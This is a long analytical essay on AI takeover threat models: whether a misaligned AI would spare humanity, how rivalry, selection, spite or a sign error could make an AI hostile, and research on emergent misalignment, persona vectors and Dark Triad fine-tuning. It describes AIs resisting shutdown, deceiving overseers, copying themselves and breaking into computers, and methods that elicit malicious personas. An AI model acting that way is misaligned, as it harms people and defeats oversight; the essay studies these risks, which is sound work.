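A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly 20 times as much energy as humanity now uses. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need only 0.8 terawatts. Even if crops turned half a percent of the light they received into food, 160 terawatts of light would feed everyone. But on a trillionth, the Earth's surface would freeze, and people would have to live in heated shelters and farm under lamps. A billionth, about twice the sunlight that reaches the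 Earth today, would be enough to leave the planet as it is.

Besides giving up some sunlight, an AI that protected people would delay its industrial expansion. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that this delay would probably be less than a month. He thinks the AI would therefore lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

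An AI might accept that loss even if the value of its own projects rose in direct proportion to the resources it had, because saving the people who already exist is a one-time act that takes limited resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives the example of an AI that counts each killing as a loss of 1, a star that it uses itself as a gain of 1,000, and a star that people use as a gain of 10. Sparing eight billion people is then worth eight million stars to it. But it would never give people a star of their own, because it would give up 1,000 to gain 10, so humanity would survive on Earth and get nothing else.

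On the same numbers, the AI would kill everyone if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy of 100 billion stars, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of everything it could reach. People need an AI that either weighs what it gives up as a fraction of its total resources or refuses to kill for gain at all. Most humans would refuse to wipe out an inhabited planet in exchange for a galaxy, and most of those would refuse regardless of how many stars it had.

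### Caring in the right way

Soares agreed that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would choose that way. "Satisfying the preferences of weak beings" can mean many things, and he thought most of them would be bad for people. For instance, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the people who wished most carefully would survive. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and would then have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

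Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website. An AI might satisfy people's desires for revenge as well as their desires for love. It might govern people by the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count about as much as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. They use these examples to argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, not to predict what an AI would do.

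Christiano thought this made kindness sound much harder than it is. If a helper finds that the creatures she is trying to help hate what she is doing, she tries something else. She does not need a complete theory of their welfare to notice that they do not want to be killed. He asked Soares to imagine a weak alien species wondering whether humans would kill it. If humans had no reason to kill the aliens, cared about them slightly and could talk to them, he thought humans would probably leave the aliens alone or help them in ways the aliens liked.

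Soares replied that people's preferences are inconsistent and change as they get what they ask for. Someone could agree to each of a hundred changes and end up with a life he would have rejected at the start. Teenagers often have foolish philosophies, and some would commit themselves to one forever if they had the power. A helper who gave people power before they had the wisdom to use it might ruin them while respecting every request.

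He also doubted that humans are kind in the way Christiano's argument requires. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish. But if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings that understood friendship, he would choose that, whatever the fish had wanted. He guessed that most people would treat young alien civilisations the same way. If so, humans, the only intelligent species observed so far, don't have the trait that people would need in an AI.

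Some human cases support Soares. People can mean well toward weaker people and still have strong opinions about what those people should become. Over more than a century, Canadian governments and churches put about 150,000 Indigenous children into residential schools, and many of the people responsible believed they were doing the children good. It would have been easy to ask the families what they wanted. The schools cut children off from their families and languages, and thousands died there.

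However, the long list of ways to misunderstand kindness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of bad interpretations does not determine how likely training is to produce one. Human writing contains many examples of helpers who ask before they act.

Soares has a better argument that doesn't depend on counting. An AI's other preferences could distort its concern for people. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI with a slight wish to preserve humans would similarly want to alter them. If slightly altered people required the same resources and the AI liked them better, it would give them the few resources it had set aside for humanity. An AI that cared about the particular people who already exist would not do this, just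 as most parents would not exchange their children for improved versions, but that kind of concern is more specific than a general liking for humans.

The exchange brought the two men closer. Soares said it had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep the people who already exist and change them, instead of killing them. Given the argument, he put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 or more. He was also unsure whether he should be more than 90% confident in his own position. Christiano agreed that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to people, it mattered whether they survived in their bodies or only as stored copies. If it devoted a billionth, he did not think they would have to die at all.

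### Whether slight kindness would last

An AI might start out slightly kind and then change. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that the idea of kindness to existing beings would stop making sense after enough reflection. A premodern farmer might have found it strange that future people would do nothing for the spirits he believed made his crops grow. They do nothing because they stopped believing in spirits, not because they became callous. Habryka expected a superintelligence to revise ideas such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" just as thoroughly, with unpredictable results. He thought he might decide on reflection that it was kinder not to favour beings merely because they were already alive.

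Christiano pointed out that this is partly a prediction about what humans would do if they thought for a long time, and he did not believe that they would abandon 99% of their kindness to existing beings. The comparison with spirits is also limited, because the farmer's descendants discovered that the spirits did not exist, whereas a superintelligence would find that people exist and can say what they want.

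Christiano found one argument against his position compelling. Evolution shaped human motives mostly while our ancestors were not very clever. A clever agent can work out when being considerate will benefit it, so it gains little from being kind when it won't. If evolution had continued to select people strongly as they became more intelligent, it might eventually have removed much of their kindness. Developers do keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. Christiano thought this would matter only if kindness put an AI at a disadvantage in training, but he accepted that enough training on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would eventually remove it. An AI that learned mainly by helping patients would face much less pressure to lose its kindness than one that learned by driving rival firms out of business.

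A very small amount of kindness would put an AI at almost no disadvantage in ordinary competition. Suppose two groups of AIs repeatedly reinvest what they have, and one gives away a millionth of its resources each round. After 1,000 rounds it would be only 0.1% behind, and after a million it would still have 37% as much as its rival. But AIs can redesign themselves, and one that cared only about winning could deliberately remove even a tiny disadvantage. A race between AIs could also increase the resources needed to save people. If the competitors' industry were heating the oceans, a slightly kind AI might have to build shelters for billions of people while its rivals built factories.

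Greenblatt adds that a slightly kind AI might be too impatient to wait. An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would count a month's delay to all its projects as a loss of about 0.08%, more than 800 times the loss that a concern of one millionth would justify. The AI might also never get around to helping, as large organisations often fail to do easy things they mildly favour.

### How likely survival would be

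Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate roughly what would happen if AIs with goals their developers did not intend took over. He thinks it is about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough. This gives a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, that the motive exists and is sufficient. He raises this slightly because the AIs might care about people a good deal. He then allows for deaths from other causes, such as the takeover itself. His final estimate is a 25% chance of extinction, with about 35% of people dying if humanity survives. The expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

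He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His 85% also includes motives unrelated to friendliness. For example, an AI completely indifferent to people might still keep them alive because it expects to meet aliens who would pay it for having done so. Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this is the most plausible way for humans to live on after a takeover, but in their version the aliens buy a digital record of humanity and run copies of people for their own purposes.

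The commenter who described the AI that valued stars put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15%, and the chance that the AI would care about people for their own sake at only about 1%. He reasoned that developers would have to get a lot right to produce real concern for humans, and that if they had, the AI probably would not have taken over. A takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly wrong, but Christiano had already replied to a similar argument by pointing out that people are slightly kind even though evolution was not designed to produce kindness.

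The gap between 1% and Greenblatt's much higher figure therefore reflects disagreement about aliens and about whether slight kindness needs skilled design or can appear by accident. If it can appear by accident, 1% is too low for a system that learns so much from people. Even so, survivors might have only a tiny share of resources. If an AI gave humanity a millionth of what it had, people could be richer than they are today but have no say over the rest.

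## The case that an advanced AI would be hostile

A hostile AI wants to harm people for the sake of the harm, like a boy who torments a rat for fun. An AI can also act against people without being hostile, like a farmer who poisons the rats in his barn but would stop if they stopped eating his grain. People have suggested that an AI might turn on humanity because of rivalry, a drive to dominate, competition among AIs, revenge or spite. Most of these would produce an AI that, like the farmer, harms others only as a means to something else.

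### Rivalry

People could switch an AI off, change its goals or build a competitor, so an AI might have reason to treat them as rivals. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 online exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk that the person will switch it off. Russell stressed that this requires "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

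The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that killing people is risky, because others would retaliate or build robots to protect them. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective. Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1% chance of stopping the robot. The robot's choices then compare as follows, with made-up numbers for the two objections.

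| What pressing the button involves | Expected score if the robot leaves the person alone | Expected score if it presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| No drawback, as in Russell's example | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A 5% chance that other people stop the robot | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| A penalty of 0.5 for harming a person | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Russell is right about his own example, but adding a modest drawback reverses the robot's choice. Russell replied that companies do give powerful systems bad objectives. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, Russell answered that it stopped because clicks had been the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting objectives right, and that Russell was not. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about power-seeking that Thorstad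 criticises, complained in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody had addressed the main issue, how likely it is that seeking power would be an agent's best plan.

The robot would not be hostile in any of these cases. LeCun pointed out that it has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that people also want to avoid building a machine that nobody can switch off. A very powerful AI might therefore take control from people permanently and have no reason to hurt them afterwards.

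Rivalry between countries could lead to the same result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety. The winner might hope to dominate the world, but a superintelligence that escaped the winner's control "might itself become the hierarch". This could happen even if the superintelligence had no liking for dominance.

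In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call "Will AI Hate Humanity?" the wrong question because they think it makes the danger seem to depend on a machine developing human-like hostility. They would rather ask what objective a system pursues, which actions are open to it, and whether people can still intervene. They also warn that even if a system in a theoretical model has an incentive to resist shutdown, a trained system might not act on that incentive, or might not succeed.

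A catastrophe does not require hatred. An AI's attitude would still matter once it had control, because an AI that had taken over only to protect its projects could then leave people alone.

### A drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks fears of an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human intelligence comes with a wish to beat rivals and pile up resources because natural selection is competitive, and he sees no reason to expect the same of a machine. He suggests that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or dominate anyone (quoted in Shermer 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*).

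Zador and LeCun similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence does not create a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun concluded that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and that AI systems would have no survival instinct to produce that wish because they never had to evolve.

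The elephants are good evidence that an animal can be intelligent without loving power. But they don't answer Russell's argument, because his robot presses the button without any love of power. LeCun tried to answer it by arguing that goals an agent adopts only as means are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. But orangutans mostly live alone, so they would gain little by ruling one another, and they could hardly plan a long campaign to do so. An AI with a large project might gain a great deal from controlling people and be able to plan for it.

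Developers could also accidentally create a drive to dominate, for example by training AIs in contests where the winner controls the others. Even that drive would not quite be hostility. A tyrant who loves being obeyed needs living subjects and may treat them well as long as they submit. He would hurt people who resisted, but as a means of getting obedience. An AI with the same desire might be terrible to live under and still be indifferent to human welfare.

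### Selection among competing AIs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will subject AIs to natural selection, because companies and armies will copy the AIs that serve them best and drop the rest. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes do better. Hendrycks therefore expects AIs that deceive people, gain power and resist shutdown to spread, even if hardly anyone sets out to build them.

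Even a small advantage in being copied would eventually make ruthless AIs the majority if it lasted. Suppose that one AI in a thousand is ruthless and that ruthless AIs leave 2% more copies per generation than the others. Over 500 generations, the ratio of ruthless AIs to others grows by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, and ruthless AIs come to make up about 95% of the total. If people noticed ruthless behaviour and made 2% fewer copies of ruthless AIs than of others in each generation, ruthless AIs would almost disappear instead.

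The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the outcome depends on who controls which AI systems get copied. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he accepts that natural selection is a proven way of making selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works as well in computers as in living things. But *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares present-day AI development to the domestication of animals. Companies, customers and regulators prefer obedient and helpful systems, sometimes so strongly that the systems flatter their users. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, none of which would help it escape.

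The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In an April 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AIs reproduce, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs copy themselves in an open environment. In these ecosystems, selfish copying reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. For example, parasites evolved without anyone designing them in Tierra, a digital world where small programs compete for memory and processing time.

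Boudry agrees that AIs reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, and thinks some will probably get loose eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping the defenders. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding could go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also note that current AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do so.

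Selection would mostly produce selfishness, though. A male lion often kills cubs that another male fathered, because their mother will then mate with him sooner. He doesn't have to hate the cubs, and he has no reason to hunt down any whose deaths wouldn't benefit him. Parasites usually do better if their host survives. An AI that had evolved to spread copies of itself would take computers and electricity from people, deceive them and perhaps kill them, but only where that helped it spread.

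### Retaliation

People retrain AIs, delete them and make them do tedious work, so a powerful AI might retaliate for mistreatment. This assumes that the AI has preferences that the treatment frustrates. It might also punish people only to deter further attacks. Suppose that the AI would lose 5 units by punishing an attack, but would prevent two later attacks that would each do it 4 units of harm. It would gain 3 units overall, so it would punish people even if it were indifferent to their welfare. If people could no longer attack, the AI would lose 5 units by punishing them and gain nothing, so an AI interested only in deterrence would not do it.

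A vengeful AI would give up the 5 units anyway, because it would give negative weight to the welfare of people who had wronged it, and perhaps positive weight to everyone else's. Humans often behave like this, giving up money to punish a cheat they will never meet again. Brian Tomasik points out in Reducing Suffering's *Near Miss* that for thousands of years many people have thought it just for most of humanity to suffer eternal torture. An AI that learned justice from people might learn some of this too, but one without human social drives would have no obvious reason to want revenge.

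Deterrence could turn into something very like revenge. A threat works better if others believe the AI will carry it out even when doing so no longer helps the AI. An AI that could modify itself might therefore make itself unable to back down. If the threat failed, it would then harm people without gaining anything, even though it had adopted the policy purely for its own benefit.

### Spite

A spiteful agent will accept a loss in order to make someone else worse off. Competition can reward this if success depends on doing better than others. Suppose that N AIs compete, and one of them pays 1 unit to reduce a single rival's score by 3. The average score of its rivals falls by 3/(N − 1), so its position relative to that average changes by

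3/(N − 1) − 1

The attacker gains 2 units against a single rival and half a unit against two. It breaks even against three and loses against more, because it alone bears the burden of an attack that benefits the other competitors. Spite is therefore most advantageous in a contest between two or three AIs. The loser would usually be another AI, but it could be people if the contest were between an AI and its human overseers.

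Developers could also reward spite directly. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an AI trained on these games is rewarded for making its opponent do worse. Beating an opponent is different from harming them, and two chess players can compete fiercely and then have dinner together. But an AI might learn a more general habit of treating other agents' losses as its own gains. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering, has studied how to make AIs less likely to be spiteful for this kind of reason.

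The most direct way to get a hostile AI is to build one on purpose. An army could train a system to count enemy casualties as gains, which would give some people's welfare a negative weight. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an AI can do damage while following its instructions perfectly if its user's aim is harmful. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "Don't build one." That would work only if everybody followed it, and Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. But most people who build weapons want to win, and would call them off after a surrender. An AI would aim to hurt people forever only if its designer were much crueller than that or made a mistake.

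### Getting the sign wrong

A sign error could turn a friendly AI into a hostile one. In the formula for an AI's values, G + w × H, the error would change w, the weight on human welfare, from +0.5 to −0.5, for example. It would have no effect on an indifferent AI, whose weight is zero, so only an AI whose designers had taught it to care about people could become hostile in this way.

Tomasik calls this a near miss, meaning an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds. In his simplest example, an AI contains a perfect description of what people value, but a cosmic ray flips the sign, so the AI fills the galaxies with whatever people would hate most. He hopes this is unrealistic, and mentions precautions such as memory that corrects its own errors and separate teams that each write out the AI's goals. But people do make mistakes of this kind, and one in 2016 did more damage than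 a reply of gibberish would have. An aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a fraudulent email "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account.

Something similar happened in 2019, when Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings and a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. The bug also flipped a penalty meant to keep the text natural, so the two errors together left the model fluent. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep at the time and found the problem only after training had finished.

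This shows that a sign error can produce a competent system that aims at the opposite of what its developers want. The result can also be obvious, since anyone who read the model's output would have known something was wrong. A sign error would be most dangerous in an AI that could act before anyone checked it, or that was clever enough to behave well during the checks.

In Tomasik's other example, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates suffer from depression or other mental illnesses. This AI would not be hostile, because it would be trying to make them happy. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than with a flipped sign, because nobody would be trying to cause it. He considers this mistake slightly more realistic, though still too simple.

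### Less likely than indifference, but perhaps worse

Most writers on AI risk think true hostility is less likely than indifference. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) examined statements by experts and found that those who expect extinction attribute it to a loss of control over AIs whose goals are incompatible with human interests, not to hatred. An AI can be indifferent just by having no goal that concerns human welfare, but a hostile one must have some idea of what is good for people and prefer the opposite. If few of the goals that training could produce include concern for people, few include cruelty either, and almost no developer is trying to make an AI cruel.

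However, the more developers succeed in teaching AIs what is good for people, the easier it becomes for an AI to pursue the opposite by mistake. Tomasik suggests that the risk of such a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to give AIs human values, rises as people try and partly succeed, and falls to zero again if they succeed completely. He doesn't claim to know whether more research on AI alignment would now raise or lower this risk, and he notes that such research has large benefits either way.

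Some people worry more about hostility than indifference, even though they think it less likely. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but a hostile one would have a reason to keep people alive to hurt them, and perhaps to create more of them. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction through indifference at 20% and thinks a future of endless torment would be 1,000 times worse than extinction. A 0.02% chance of torment, or 1 in 5,000, should then worry her as much as the 20% chance of extinction. This comparison depends heavily on the factor of 1,000, which nobody can measure. If the factor were large enough, even a very improbable kind of hostility would outweigh every other risk.

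An AI could cause lasting suffering without being hostile. Few people hate chickens, but farms keep billions of them in poor conditions because it makes meat and eggs cheaper. Tomasik thinks an indifferent AI might similarly run simulations of humans or animals in unbearable pain if the results were useful to it. An AI that had learned human values slightly wrong might at least know to avoid the worst agony, so he isn't sure that such near misses would cause more suffering overall than indifferent AIs. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, add that uncontrolled AIs could cause suffering on a large scale even if their values matched those of present-day societies, which often give preventing suffering a low priority.

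A flipped sign in the AI's goal is still the worst case, because the AI would be looking for ways to make people suffer. The more accurately it understood human values, the more damage it would do. Tomasik therefore favours research on designs that would stay far from this outcome even if something went wrong. For example, an AI that knew only how to cure one disease could do great harm if its goal were reversed, but it would not know enough about people to create the future they would hate most.

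## The view that AIs take their characters from human writing

Large language models learn from human writing, so they know far more about people than an AI that could only cure one disease. That writing describes characters of every kind, from saints to sadists, and on a newer view, an AI assistant takes its character from this material. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named the view and set it out in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they credit the idea to earlier writers. If they are right, AIs resemble people because they take their characters from human writing, a reason that was missing from the argument from human variety.

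### From predicting text to playing a character

In pretraining, a model gets better at predicting human writing if it represents what the people in the writing know, want and feel. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David wants the job himself, and Linda doesn't know this. A plausible ending has to reflect both facts. A Claude model that had only been pretrained ended the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference.

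A model trained on billions of such passages learns to simulate a vast number of personas, including real people, fictional characters and machines. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever stays the same across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be recognisably the same person.

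Even before post-training, a pretrained model can serve as a crude assistant. A developer gives it the beginning of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and it continues with whatever such a character would probably say. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly refines this character, and the network still simulates personas much as it did before. On this view, the Assistant is something like a character in a story the network is writing. They think it makes sense to discuss the character's goals and values, whether or not the network has any of its own.

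Developers never specify a complete character, so the network has to fill in the rest from the characters in its training data. This would explain some odd behaviour. One Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. It is hard to see why any developer would have rewarded these claims, but they are natural for a character based mostly on humans.

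### Human variety inside one network

The argument from human variety treats AIs as new members of a population. On the persona selection view, a single network contains that variety, because a model that predicts human writing well can simulate both kind and cruel people. Training determines which of them answers the user. Two AIs could then differ as two people do, because their developers selected different characters or because one developer selected the wrong character by accident.

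This also weakens the objection that an AI would lack the brain circuits behind human kindness. A network that has learned from human writing how sympathetic people behave may be able to act out sympathy without those circuits. It could act out spite in the same way. Nearly every character that AIs learn to imitate also cares about approval, a concern Byrnes thinks AIs would lack by default.

Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They warn, for instance, that a network might portray the Assistant as resenting its developer if the Assistant seemed to have grounds for complaint, whether or not the Assistant felt anything. This differs from the case for indifference, in which training produces drives that no human has.

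Persona selection doesn't predict that good and bad characters will be as common among AIs as among humans, because developers do not choose personas at random. Christina Lu and colleagues mapped the personas inside several models and found that the Assistant persona was close to those of helpful professionals. The resulting character may still be less unified than a person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers and says it might value things that nobody intended.

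### Why one bad example can matter so much

Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the response in each training example. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how large the change could be.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a network gives a 95% chance that the Assistant is honest and competent, a 4% chance that it is careless and a 1% chance that it is malicious. An honest programmer would write insecure code unasked one time in 1,000, a careless one 20% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Training now presents one example in which the Assistant does so. To update, we multiply each starting probability by the chance that the character would write the code:

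- honest: 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095
- careless: 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008
- malicious: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The total is 0.01395, and dividing each product by it gives the new probabilities.

| Character | Before | After one unasked example | After two | After one example that the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 7% | 0.02% | 94.9% |
| Careless | 4% | 57% | 39% | 4.0% |
| Malicious | 1% | 36% | 61% | 1.1% |

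A single example makes malice 36 times as likely, because honest programmers almost never do this. The last column assumes that the user asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, and that an honest or careless programmer would supply it 90% of the time and a malicious one 95% of the time. The odds of malice then barely change, because nearly any programmer would have written the code.

Developers can use this difference through inoculation prompting, in which they keep the bad answers in the training data but change the user's request to ask for them. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

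### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them a little further) on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security holes. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the conversation presented the insecure code as educational. The persona selection model predicts this, since writing bad code as a teaching example is not a sign of bad character.

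Other narrow training has had broader effects than intended. A model fine-tuned on archaic bird names began to answer as though it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38.

The effect is weaker than we would expect from Bayes' rule. With the numbers above, each example of insecure code multiplies the odds of malice over carelessness by 2.5, so after 20 examples the odds would exceed 20 million to one. Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples, yet models with emergent misalignment still give harmless answers to most questions. A malicious person would often behave normally too, so these harmless answers don't refute the persona selection model. But Marks and colleagues themselves think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence.

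Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that largely controlled emergent misalignment. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that fine-tuning had brought out a type of character the model had already learned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four other models. Strengthening a single pattern could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

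But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written documents linked to these patterns, the models did not reliably become misaligned. They did when fine-tuned on the same content in the form of questions and answers. So a model may need to be trained to answer as a bad character, not just trained on text about one. This fits persona selection quite well, since a document about a swindler is no evidence that the Assistant is one.

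The bad character is also less consistent than the word "persona" implies. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad material, including risky financial advice and wrong medical advice. Some of the resulting models did harm and described themselves as misaligned, while others did harm but identified as aligned AI systems. Some humans are hypocrites too, but this result means that developers can't find out what character they have produced just by asking the model.

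### Training on personality questionnaires

If a network can already simulate cruel people, it should take very little training to make it act like one. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested this with the traits psychologists call the Dark Triad, which are Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. They first gave 318 people questionnaires, moral dilemmas, games and chances to lie for gain. The strongest predictor of a high overall score for dark traits was a tendency to enjoy other people's pain.

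They then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in eight ways each, which produced 56 models. The training data were standard personality questionnaires with the most extreme answers filled in. The smallest set, for Machiavellianism, had 36 items. Half the answers in each set were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so a model could not succeed just by agreeing with everything.

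| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After Machiavellian fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism, from 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Freedom from pleasure at others' pain, from 1 to 5 | 4.64 | 2.39 |
| Approves of harm that serves a greater good | 50% | 71% |
| Approves of harm that the greater good doesn't justify | 22% | 54% |
| Selfish lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 |

The test of dark traits shared no items with the training questionnaires, so the models had not simply memorised their answers. A few dozen answers could also make a model gentler. Fine-tuning on the opposite answers reduced the overall score for dark traits from 2.73 to 1.89.

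The AI models resembled antisocial people less closely than Lulla and colleagues conclude. Whichever trait they were trained on, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism, so the training may have brought out a general nastiness instead of three distinct personalities. In the human data, the researchers' statistical model predicted narcissism no better than guessing the average would have, so there was little human pattern for the narcissistic AIs to match. The experiment shows that training can easily produce these characters, but the AIs were only choosing answers in a questionnaire, and an AI that endorses harm there might behave differently when it has real work to do.

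### Traits as directions in a network

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find traits inside a model. To find "evil", for example, researchers prompt a model to give both evil and decent answers, record the network's activity during each kind, and take the difference. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that they can add to the network's activity while it writes. Adding the evil vector makes the model talk about unethical acts. The researchers also found vectors for flattery and for making things up.

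The evil vector becomes active before a model gives an evil answer, so it could serve as a warning. It also helps explain why the effects of narrow training spread. When the researchers trained models on wrong answers to maths problems, the models became more evil and more inclined to flatter and make things up. Subtracting the vector afterwards reversed the change but made the models less capable. Adding it during training, which the researchers compare to a vaccine, worked better because the model could then fit the bad examples without changing its own character.

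These experiments suggest that a friendly assistant and a malicious one can be nearly the same network with one quantity changed, much like the sign error that could make a friendly AI hostile. If a network represents cruelty well enough to avoid it, someone can also use that representation to make the network act cruelly. However, the experiments used two small models, and finding a vector for evil does not show that a network contains a complete evil person.

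The raw material for these traits seems to come mainly from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotions in the internal activity of pretrained models as easily as in that of finished assistants. Post-training rearranged these patterns of activity but did not create them.

### Which people an assistant takes after

An assistant can pick up habits from stories that never mention AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person seeking advice insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In later conversations on other subjects, the model did the same in 16% of cases when the user insulted it, and never when the user was polite. When it was trained only on harmless stories, it did so in 0.9% of cases with rude users.

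The assistant copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The two quirks were swapped in half the runs to make the comparison fair. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. It even copied characters with sweatshirts or mugs from universities such as Yale and MIT more often (about 50%) than otherwise identical characters with links to less prestigious universities (about 22%).

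An AI assistant therefore takes its character disproportionately from the people in human writing who resemble it, and most helpful, knowledgeable people are fairly decent. But a kindly adviser who secretly takes revenge is a worse influence than an obvious villain, because the adviser resembles the assistant more.

*Story Imprinting* also poses a problem for the persona selection model. A story about two humans doesn't describe the Assistant, and people who mention bees when contradicted are not a recognisable type. The researchers suggest that the network reacts to situations that look similar from the inside, which needn't involve choosing a whole character. Most of the stories were presented as answers to a user's request for a story, which may be why they had more influence than the documents Vetter and colleagues used. The researchers also got mixed results when they diluted the stories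 with other text, so a few bad stories might have much less effect in ordinary pretraining.

### Learning from fictional AIs

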